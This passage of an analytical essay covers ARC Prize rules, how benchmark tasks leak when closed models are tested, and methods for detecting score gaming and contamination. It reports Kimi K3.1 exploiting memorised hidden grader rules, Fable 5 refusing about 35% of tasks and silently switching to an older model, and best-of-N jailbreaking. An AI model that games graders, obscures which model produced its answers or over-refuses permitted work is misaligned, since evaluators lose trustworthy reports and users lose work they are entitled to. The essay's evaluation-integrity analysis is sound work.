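The 2024 rules also let a team learn its final score before deciding whether to publish. A company could therefore get an independent score on hidden tasks, advertise it and keep its method secret. Since 2025, teams have had to publish before they receive their official private score. This closes the loophole but makes publishing riskier, because a team reveals its method before knowing whether it has won anything. MindsAI, by then at Tufa Labs, accepted these terms in 2025 and received $5,000 for third place.

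Open code gives later entrants a better starting point. The 2025 winner, NVIDIA's team NVARC, built on the ARChitects' 2024 program. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with one of their own that contained no neural network. Their program needed less than five minutes of the contest's computing time for all 240 hidden puzzles, leaving the rest for NVARC's. The combination scored 31.53% on the live leaderboard. That score mostly reflects what NVARC had already built, so a high rank in an open contest is weaker evidence of a team's own contribution than it would be if every team had started from scratch.

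Publication also makes cheating easier to find. In 2019 Kaggle held a contest to predict how quickly animals listed on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, would find a home. The winning team had collected the answers for the animals in the private test set and hidden them in an extra data file. Its program looked up the answers for only some of the animals, so that its score would seem plausible. Another contestant discovered this months later while helping the website start using the winning program, and Kaggle disqualified the team.

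The team had the answers before its program ran, so cutting off the internet during the test would not have stopped it. Only reading the program and its data could reveal the trick, and even that took months. ARC's hidden puzzles are safer from this kind of cheating because their answers have never been on a public website. Still, published code deters cheating only if somebody has the time and a reason to read it. Organisers should therefore pay a reviewer to inspect the winning programs before they hand out the prize money.

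Inspecting an entrant's code cannot reveal whether a large language model it uses was trained on thousands of ARC-like puzzles. The ARC Prize rules for 2026 require entrants to release their own code under a very permissive licence, and to use other people's code only if its licence allows public sharing. A team can meet both conditions with a model that anyone may download but whose training data only its developer knows.

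### Rewarding teams that publish early

Teams that only have to publish at the end of a competition have an incentive to keep their methods secret until then. To encourage teams to share ideas sooner, ARC Prize offered mid-season awards for ARC-AGI-3 on 30 June and 30 September 2026. On each date, the top three teams that had published their programs received $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500.

The $25,000 award for publishing code was well chosen for the leading team. Publishing helps its rivals, and if one of them overtakes it by the end of the contest, the leader gets $15,000 instead of $40,000, a loss equal to the award. A leader should therefore publish if it expects to lose at most one place by doing so. The third-placed team gets only $2,500 for publishing, which does not make up for even an 11% risk of losing $25,000 later. The awards therefore attract code mainly from leaders, whose code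 is also what others can learn most from.

The grand prize can discourage teams from publishing. Each percentage point of a team's chance of winning $700,000 is worth $7,000, so a leading team has a financial reason to keep its methods secret if publishing would lower that chance by more than about 3.6 points. This hardly matters while every team scores far below 100%, but it could keep the best methods secret in a year when one team is close.

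The publication date also determines how long rivals can use a team's program before entries close. A team that published on 30 June gave its rivals 125 days before the 2 November deadline, while one that waited until 30 September gave them 33. With equal awards on both dates, a team that expected to lead in September could withhold its program in June at the cost of one award. Organisers who want early publication could pay more on the first date.

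Tufa Labs published its program, The Duck, in time for the June award, won that award and later won the contest. This is only one case, and the team may have kept improvements to itself over the following months, but it shows that a strong team can publish early and still win the final prize.

Mid-season awards create some gaming risks. Organisers have to base them on scores that entrants have already seen, because revealing final-game scores in June would let teams tune to those games. The awards therefore pay for adaptive overfitting more directly than the final prizes do. They also make copying attractive. ARC Prize told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy an existing program, and two of the three June winners had built on its official template. Copying spreads good methods, but a team can also make small changes to someone else's program and submit variants until one scores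 well by luck.

### Offline machines and small computing budgets

Running contest entries offline keeps the hidden tasks from leaking and stops programs from getting answers from a person or a commercial model. Entrants get back only their score.

The computing limit does more to keep scores meaningful than to protect the tasks. In 2024 an entry could use about $10 worth of computing, and in 2025 about $50. With no limit, a team could raise its score by paying for more computing and trying more candidate solutions. Chollet and colleagues estimated that one such program could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by writing and testing about 100 million candidate programs per puzzle. They concluded that any search-based method's score means little unless the computing budget is known. Giving every team the same limit also lets people without much money compete.

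The offline rule excludes closed commercial models, and most of the strongest would be too expensive anyway. ARC Prize's run of GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with the standard harness cost $26,000, or about $470 per game. A contest entry, by contrast, had one graphics processor for nine hours.

The effect of keeping the contest offline has varied from year to year. In 2024 ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard that allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of computing. Its best score was 53.6%, almost the same as the offline winner's 53.5%. By the end of 2025, Poetiq's system built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per puzzle, while the offline entry NVARC had reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later an offline program solved over 90% of such puzzles. Because offline programs can fall well behind other AI systems and later catch up, the contest's winning score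 is a poor guide to the state of the art at any one time.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists ARC-AGI-3 systems in two groups. The first contains programs that ran offline on hidden games for at most nine hours. The second contains commercial models that ran on the public games with no time limit, and whose builders reported the scores themselves. The public games are easier, so a higher score in the second group does not show that a system is better.

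Limits on computing also reward skill at fitting a model onto small machines. The 176-billion-parameter model that Frieder describes would take up about 352 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, while the four graphics processors allowed for ARC-AGI-2 have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder's system leaves out parts of the model that contribute little and stores most of the model's numbers in three bits, which would bring it down to roughly 66 gigabytes. It also uses a small helper model to guess the next words, so the large one only has to check them. These techniques don't improve the model's reasoning, but it is reasonable for a prize for efficient programs to reward them.

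### Paying for ideas

A contest that pays only for scores gives entrants little reason to try a promising method that does not work well yet. ARC Prize therefore also pays for papers. Judges rate each paper from 0 to 5 on accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. The accuracy rating depends on the leaderboard score, and the other five depend on the judges' opinion.

Prizes for papers can direct money to very different work than prizes for scores. In the 2025 ARC Prize, the best paper won $50,000, twice as much as the highest score. It described the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that improves its answer over several rounds. The model scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a third of the score of the winning team, NVARC, which used a version of the model as one component of its program. The third-place paper's method, which scored 4%, starts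 with an untrained network for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle.

In 2026, ARC Prize raised the total for its *Paper Prize* to $450,000 and set aside $375,000 of that for papers with an average rating above 4.5. Such a paper needs more than 27 of 30 points, so even with full marks for everything else, it needs more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy. Entries with low accuracy scores could still compete for the three top paper prizes, but had little chance at the larger pool.

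ARC Prize also set aside a $275,000 Grand Prize for the best write-up of an ARC-AGI-2 solution. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. If that means the write-up prize, it would account for more than half of the roughly $450,000 Chen received. First place on ARC-AGI-2 and second on ARC-AGI-3 were worth $90,000 together, and an equal share of the 85% bonus would add $37,500. The prize money therefore depended much less on a few lucky puzzles than it would have under the March rules.

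Judged prizes reward clear explanations and methods that others can reuse, but they can also reward authors who make an ordinary method sound new or general. This is harder to prevent when there are many papers, and the number of ARC Prize papers rose from 90 in 2025 to 708 in 2026. If three judges each spent half an hour on every 2026 paper, they would need more than 1,000 hours in total. Judges who are short of time may fall back on the leaderboard score or the quality of the writing. ARC Prize keeps the ratings private, which prevents authors from using them to tailor later papers to the judges' taste but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings were fair.

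### Live scores and final scores

If teams had fitted their programs closely to the live leaderboard, their scores should have dropped on the final tasks. ARC Prize's list of high scores from 2025, which appears to come from the live leaderboard, includes three of the eventual winners.

| Team | Live score | Final private score |
|---|---|---|
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
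| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

All three scores fell, by 2.9 points on average. Chance alone could explain each drop, and some decline is normal when teams choose the version that scored highest partly through luck. The list leaves out NVARC, so it probably dates from before the deadline, and the teams may have changed their programs afterwards. The scores show no sign of severe overfitting, but three teams are too few to rule out a moderate amount.

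The company Giotto.ai led that list with 27.08% but is missing from the final top five. Its score would have had to fall below 6.53% for it to drop out on score alone, and that fall is far too large for bad luck to explain. The company may have been ineligible or unwilling to publish, but ARC Prize (2025) gives no reason in its review of the contest.

There is a similar hint for 2026. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the live ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, while the winning final score was 72.56%. If that entry was eligible for the final ranking, its score must have fallen by at least three points. A drop of that size on 55 games could easily be due to chance.

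### How the winning systems worked

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the contest entries as "purpose-built", so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than the same scores from an ordinary commercial model would be. But the winning programs contain methods that would work elsewhere.

In 2024, the ARChitects trained a publicly downloadable language model on many ARC-like puzzles, including altered copies of existing ones. For each hidden puzzle, their program trained the model further on the example grids, produced several possible answers, and preferred those that stayed the same when it altered the puzzle, for instance by rotating it. NVARC's 2025 program used an improved version of this method and many more synthetic puzzles.

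Test-time training is a general method, and it clearly mattered. Chollet and colleagues noted that no program that predicted answers directly with a fixed model had scored above 11% on ARC-AGI-1. The synthetic puzzles prepared models for this one benchmark. No published comparison shows how much each contributed to the winning scores, and the two are hard to separate because a model that has practised on similar puzzles can also learn more from a few examples.

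By 2026 the leading entries looked more like ordinary AI coding assistants. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2, several copies of a model independently write programs for a puzzle's rule and test them on the examples. Another step checks their solutions and corrects the answers. In the games, the system tries a few moves at a time to test its guesses about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files, which it can consult after the model has lost track of earlier moves. A programmer could use most of this for other problems. But Frieder's training of some versions of the model was closer to preparation for the contest. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on recordings of the system at work.

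The June award winners differed in the same way. The Duck treats each game as a programming problem, with the model writing and running short pieces of code to study the screen and choose moves. Tufa Labs found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse, and credited its progress to better models and to showing them images of the game. The runner-up, Reki, used fixed rules that favoured exploratory clicks on small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Such rules help in games that use buttons like these, but probably in few other places.

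Tufa Labs' account suggests that much of the progress in 2026 came from better general models. This is plausible, since downloadable models improved a great deal during the year. But it is the team's own assessment, and developers may have trained those models on ARC-like puzzles.

Faisal reports that another 2026 entry, a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the live ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A network that small has little room for general knowledge, so it presumably learned mostly from grid puzzles. It still scored higher than the 2025 winner did on the private puzzles. A score of about 35% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning. Chen's 91.25% is harder to explain by narrow training alone, but the score does not show how much of the difference came from general ability.

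Organisers could test how much each winning program relies on general methods by running it, unchanged, on a few dozen puzzles of a kind they had not announced. A program that relied mainly on general methods should still solve many of them. Basing part of the prize on that result would give entrants more reason to build general methods and less reason to generate another million grid puzzles.

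## Testing closed commercial models without leaking the tasks

Models such as GPT and Claude cannot run offline on a contest's machines, so organisers who want to test one have to send the hidden tasks to a company that wants a high score. Withholding the answers gives little protection, because people need only about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and a few employees could solve all 120 semi-private puzzles in a day.

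Test tasks can leak by accident. A company may store the prompts sent to its models so that it can fix faults or look for misuse, and an engineer may later add those prompts to the training data without knowing that they include a benchmark.

The tasks also go out often. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 models or model families from 14 developers, all dated between June and November 2026. If each of those tests had an independent 1% chance of leaking the tasks, the chance of at least one leak would be

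1 − 0.99^38 ≈ 32%

Nobody knows the real risk per test, and a leak to one company helps only that company unless the tasks reach the open web.

### How ARC Prize tests a model

In November 2025 ARC Prize announced the ARC Prize Verified programme, because companies were advertising ARC-AGI scores they had measured in different ways. Only scores that ARC Prize itself measures on hidden tasks count as verified.

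ARC Prize chooses which models to test at its own discretion. Its testing policy requires a company that sells access to a model to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that a company with many customers needs a model that is good at more than one benchmark. This is a reasonable guard against crude overfitting, but a large company can afford to train on millions of ARC-like puzzles without making its model worse at anything else.

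The company must then agree to zero data retention, meaning it does not store the prompts or the model's answers. Where appropriate, the two sides also sign a confidentiality agreement.

ARC Prize publishes a configuration file with the model's name, its reasoning level and a limit on how much text it may process. The name does not always identify which model produced the answers. Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter that passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored about ten points lower on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, than it had at the June launch. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch only in a separate log. An evaluator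 who does not read such logs could credit one model with another's answers.

ARC Prize keeps web search off during the run because a search query could put a hidden task on the web. It runs each configuration only once, which limits the exposure and the expense but leaves the score more subject to chance than an average over several runs would be.

The policy also caps the cost of each run on semi-private tasks at $10,000, but ARC Prize made an exception for GPT-6 Astra. It ran the model on the semi-private games 12 times, at six reasoning levels with each of two harnesses, and put the cost of each run at between $17,000 and $50,000. The total comes to roughly $360,000. A limit that applies to some models and not others makes their scores harder to compare, so the foundation should either enforce it or drop it.

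ARC Prize publishes each score with the run's cost at retail prices. Its own rules give it at most 30 days after a new model's release to publish, and sponsors cannot ask for a longer delay. But there is no deadline for models that are never released, so a company could in principle have several unreleased versions tested and release only the best, much as Meta did on Arena. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, which should limit this. Publishing the number of unreleased versions it has tested for each company would be a better safeguard.

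### Who oversees and pays for the tests

A panel of three academics oversees the process: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They review the policy and the methods but not every result, so they are more likely to catch a bad rule than a badly run test. After consulting the panel, the foundation's board can remove a score, announce the removal and permanently ban a company.

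ARC Prize receives some of its donations from companies whose models it tests, and five AI laboratories helped fund the development of ARC-AGI-3. The terms are much better than those OpenAI had for FrontierMath, because ARC Prize names its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it.

Companies still have some influence through early access. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives results dated 24 July, the day Anthropic launched that model. The testing window was so short that the foundation could run ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning level.

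### Two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1

On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its FrontierMath record, ARC Prize published scores for the same preview of o3. OpenAI had asked for tests at two levels of computing, with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs that the foundation later re-estimated:

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
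|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Earlier in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5%, so this was a very large improvement. However, OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because those puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version that wasn't trained on them and could not say how much the training had helped.

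The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and it scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles at medium reasoning effort. The 23-point drop on 100 puzzles is too large to be chance, but it does not show that training on ARC puzzles had inflated the first score, because the model and the amount of computing had changed too. As with FrontierMath, the December score came from a system that customers could not buy.

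The lower score is also weak evidence against a leak, because the released model should have scored higher than 53% if OpenAI had trained it on the puzzles the company received in December.

### Why ARC Prize would not test Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could get them without handing over the questions.

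Anthropic had a safety reason. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when the company can compare many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Each looks like a single odd prompt on its own. Large espionage or extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

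Anthropic promised not to train on the stored data. Its staff could not read the data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could see a conversation, for instance after an automated system had flagged it. A tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless the system had flagged the content or the law required the company to keep it.

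With these protections, the extra risk to ARC's puzzles was probably small. A coloured grid is unlikely to look like a cyberattack, and zero retention also depends on a promise that outsiders cannot check. But an exception for Anthropic would have made it harder to insist on the rule with everyone else. ARC's refusal left one of the strongest models available without a verified score at launch. Epoch AI did test Fable 5 on FrontierMath, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 87% and 88%.

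Business customers had more influence over Anthropic's data retention requirement than a benchmark did. Anthropic offered its next major model, Opus 5, without data retention in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and ARC Prize tested it. Anthropic then relaxed the requirement when it launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes this to companies' difficulty using the models with sensitive information. Retention remains the default, but Anthropic now tells some organisations that they may use Fable without it.

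By 22 November, ARC Prize had listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and the newer Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is therefore probably one of the exempt organisations, although its results table doesn't include the date of the Fable 5 test or the data terms.

### What contracts and new tasks can do

A zero-retention agreement works best against drift, because a prompt that the company has deleted cannot end up in its training data a year later. It is much weaker against deliberate cheating. ARC Prize can threaten to exclude a company that cheats, but it is unlikely to detect the cheating because it cannot inspect the company's servers.

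The agreement also doesn't stop a company from recognising ARC puzzles as they arrive and giving them extra computing time. Organisers could check for this by sending the same public puzzles from their known account and from an ordinary customer's account. If the known account scored clearly higher, the company would be giving it special treatment.

ARC Prize's other main defence is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. This makes old leaks useless even if nobody discovers them, but it cannot show that earlier scores were unaffected by leaks. New models also come out faster than new versions of the benchmark. OpenAI alone has five dated entries in the results table between 9 July and 17 November 2026, so tasks that leaked in one test could have helped several later models.

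ARC Prize also keeps using old versions of its benchmark, and has sent out the same 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles since 2024. A leak of these puzzles would now matter little, because ten of the 38 recent entries score 98.5% and can hardly improve.

### What comparisons between sets can show

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing models' scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more chance to train on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap between the two scores may mean that the semi-private tasks have been exposed too. But the gap also shrinks as models approach a perfect score. For the o3 preview, it fell from 7.1 to 4 points when OpenAI gave the same model more computing power, with no new exposure.

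For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear whether models should be expected to score higher on the public games or the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* said the public games were easier by design, and gave this as the reason Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private games. By November, ARC Prize's policy described the public games as harder.

The foundation also uses the gap to decide whether to accept outside developers' open-source systems. On ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within three points of each other. That is too strict for sets of 120 puzzles. If a system solves about half of them, chance alone will put its two scores more than three points apart about two times in three, so the rule will turn away many systems whose developers did not cheat.

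A comparison between the semi-private and the fully private tasks would be better evidence, because no company has ever received the private ones. Suppose a model would solve a share a of the tasks honestly, and its developer has trained it on a leaked share λ. Its expected score on the semi-private tasks is then

a + λ(1 − a)

while its score on the private tasks stays at a. If a is 60%, the developer would need to have used about 30% of the tasks before the difference became statistically significant on two sets of 120. If a is 90%, it would need well over half.

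The comparison is impossible for closed models, because sending them the private tasks would make those tasks semi-private. It works for models with published weights, because the organisers can run them offline. Yi-Chia Chen's program scored 91.25% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, close to what the best commercial models score on the semi-private ones. Such scores are therefore possible without a leak, but a different system's result doesn't show that the commercial models achieved theirs without one.

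Organisers could test closed models on only half of the semi-private tasks for a year, then on both halves. A new model that did much better on the half already used would probably have been trained on it. During that first year, every score would be less precise because it would be based on half as many tasks.

Another option is to check whether a model improves as much on a different hidden benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 1.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and about two months later Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results did not rule out broader gains in reasoning, and Ning later agreed that there were some broader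 gains. Such a comparison can show that an improvement is narrower than it looked, but not whether it came from leaked tasks or from practice on similar games.

### Sealed hardware

Organisers would not have to trust a company to delete the tasks if neither side could read the other's data. Some processors can encrypt the memory a program uses, so even the machine's owner cannot read it, and can issue a signed record of the software that ran. A company could load its model onto such a machine, the organisers could load the tasks, and only the score would come out.

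If the hardware had no security flaw, this would show that the tasks had not leaked during the run and identify the exact version of the model. It would not show that customers get the same version, or that the model had not already been trained on a million similar puzzles. It would also be expensive, because the largest models run on many processors and the company would have to adapt its software to the sealed machines. If a run failed, the company's engineers could not read the full logs to find out why. A company has little reason to accept all this while a signed promise is enough to get its score onto the leaderboard.

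## Checking a reported score for signs of gaming

Most people who read a benchmark score cannot inspect the developer's training data or the hidden tasks. They can still learn a lot from how the developer obtained the score and from other public results, by asking these questions in order:

1. Who ran the test? A developer that tests its own model can choose the settings and decide which result to publish, so the organisers' own measurement is better evidence.
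2. Which tasks did the model get? A score on public tasks may come partly from training on them, and developers sometimes leave tasks out.
3. Which version of the model produced the score, and with which harness? As with o3, customers may only be able to buy a different version.
4. How many tries did the model have at each task, and how many versions did the developer test?
5. Does the score hold up on fresh tasks that are equally hard?

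A reported score can depend on which tasks were left out and how the test was set up. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. If a model scored 75% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 71.6%. The effect is usually much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and calculates that leaving them out of another leaderboard would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points. The test set-up made a bigger difference. Scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness and raised its limits in February 2026.

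The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any one try. If it gets three tries and one success is enough, it will score about 94%. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* instead averages three attempts per task, which would give the same model 60%.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. Few readers could do these checks themselves, so it is reasonable to demand them of organisers.

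### Old tasks against fresh ones

The best check is to test the model on new tasks that are built in the same way as the old ones and that it cannot have seen. If the model does much worse on the new tasks, it may have had an unfair advantage on the old ones.

Suppose a model solves 84% of 120 public tasks and 72% of 120 fresh ones. With scores p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ tasks, the standard error of the gap is

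√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which here comes to 5.3 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is 2.3 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size only about 2% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Writing 1,000 fresh tasks instead of 120 would only reduce the standard error to 3.6 points, because the old set would still be small.

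By this calculation, luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but the fresh tasks may be harder. If people solve 90% of the old tasks and 80% of the fresh ones, difficulty could explain 10 of the 12 points, and the other two could easily be chance. A gap is evidence of gaming only if people find both sets equally hard.

A weak model can score zero on a harder test without having gamed an easier one. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and 0% on a newer one called DeepSWE, and took this as a sign that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier, possibly contaminated tests. DeepSWE is harder than SWE-bench Pro, though, and that could also explain the gap.

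### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built replicas of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to test whether years of tuning to the same pictures had inflated the scores. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the collection that CIFAR-10's creators had used. For ImageNet, they gathered photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. At least ten online workers judged whether each photo matched its label, and the researchers chose 10,000 photos that workers accepted about as often as the original ones.

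Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The researchers divided such a fall into three parts:

fall = effect of tuning to the old pictures + difference between the two sets + chance

Chance could account for only about one point on 10,000 pictures. If tuning had caused the rest, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had learned from years of scores on the old pictures. In fact the best models lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new score was roughly

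new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

so a model with 90% on the old pictures would get about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 98% would get 93%. This is strong evidence that the progress was real, though it cannot rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

The new ImageNet photos seemed harder than the originals, even though the researchers had tried to match the two sets. When they instead chose the photos that workers accepted most often, scores were two points higher than on the original set.

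Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found out why the matching had failed. Ten workers give only a rough measure of how clear a photo is. Most photos from Flickr were less clear than ImageNet's, so a Flickr photo that eight of ten workers accepted was more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet photo with the same result. In a simple model of this effect, the share of the replica that matches the original as intended is

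n / (n + c)

where n is the number of workers per photo and c is larger when photos differ less in clarity. The rest of the replica resembles unfiltered photos. If c is 4, ten workers give a share of 71% and forty give 91%. Engstrom and colleagues showed the photos to forty new workers, who accepted 85% of the original ones and 81% of the replica's. After correcting for this, they could not explain only 3.6 points of an average fall of 11.7.

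Anyone who uses a handful of human testers to match the difficulty of new puzzles to that of old ones can make the same mistake. They can correct it by measuring the difficulty again with different people after choosing the puzzles.

New tasks that are as hard as the old ones for people may still be harder for models. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that models found hardest. Equal human difficulty is necessary before a lower score on the new tasks counts as evidence of gaming, but it does not prove gaming. Testing a few models that cannot have seen the old tasks also helps. If their scores fall too, the new tasks are probably harder for models in general.

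### GSM1k

A replica from 2024 included that comparison. GSM8k is a public set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, which language model developers used widely at the time. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k. They matched it to GSM8k on the number of steps in a solution and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

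- They showed people four old problems and one new one and asked which was new. People were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. People solved 4.1 old problems on average and 4.4 new ones.
- They tested two models from before GSM8k existed, which did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Each set has more than 1,000 problems, so the standard error of the difference between a model's two scores is below two points, and chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

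The leading models may still have seen GSM8k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a clear gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. If so, contamination would add little to their scores.

A model can also show a gap without relying only on memorisation. The small model Phi-2 lost six points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

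### MaxxBench

A cheaper way to renew a test is to change the tasks it already has. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in 2026, takes 89 coding tasks from DeepSWE and alters the requirements or the starting code. A changed task might, for example, require lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison for two models:

| | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Fall |
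|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These drops are probably not due to chance. They would be about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors if the two versions were separate samples of 89 tasks, and comparing each task with its own altered copy is more precise.

But an extra requirement adds another way to fail, so the changed tasks may be harder for everyone. Without a human comparison like the one for GSM1k, these drops in score are weaker evidence of gaming than the smaller drops Zhang and colleagues found. Reading the failed solutions would help show the cause, since a model that relies on memory should often give the correct solution to the original task. If the new task is simply harder, the model should make other kinds of mistake.

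### Signs that a model remembers the test

When nobody has built a replica of the test, a reader can look for signs that a model has seen the original. These signs are weaker evidence than results on a replica, because seeing a task may not have raised the model's score much.

The most direct sign is that a model writes out test questions that aren't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to the next questions in the test. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example", compared with 9% for DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base.

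The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. Its HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to 3.7%. Its true average is probably between the two.

Memory tests also give false alarms. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of a test called WinoGrande, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can write the second after reading the first. In another method, the tester removes one option from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on three leading models, which could guess some of the missing options even in newly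 written questions. If the other options are 10, 20 and 30, 40 is an obvious guess. The tester can therefore learn little from the success rate without comparing it with the rate on new questions.

Some benchmark builders put a canary string in their test files, which is a long random code that developers can search for to remove the files from their training data. If a model can complete the code, it has almost certainly trained on something that contained it, because the chance of guessing even eight random characters from 0–9 and a–f is about one in four billion. But a model that cannot complete the code may still have trained on copies of the tasks that never had it, or from which somebody had deleted it.

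A model may also know something that the task never told it, such as the ARC colour code that appeared in Gemini 3's reasoning. An audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden grading tests in 23% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while the previous version, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors changed a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still followed the rule. That is better evidence than the statement alone, because a model might guess a sensible rule but should drop it once the task contradicts it.

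One of the examples is less convincing. A task asked for music for four voices, and Kimi listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so Kimi might have produced them without having seen the test.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified automatically checks each bug fix with tests hidden from the model. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, but on 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

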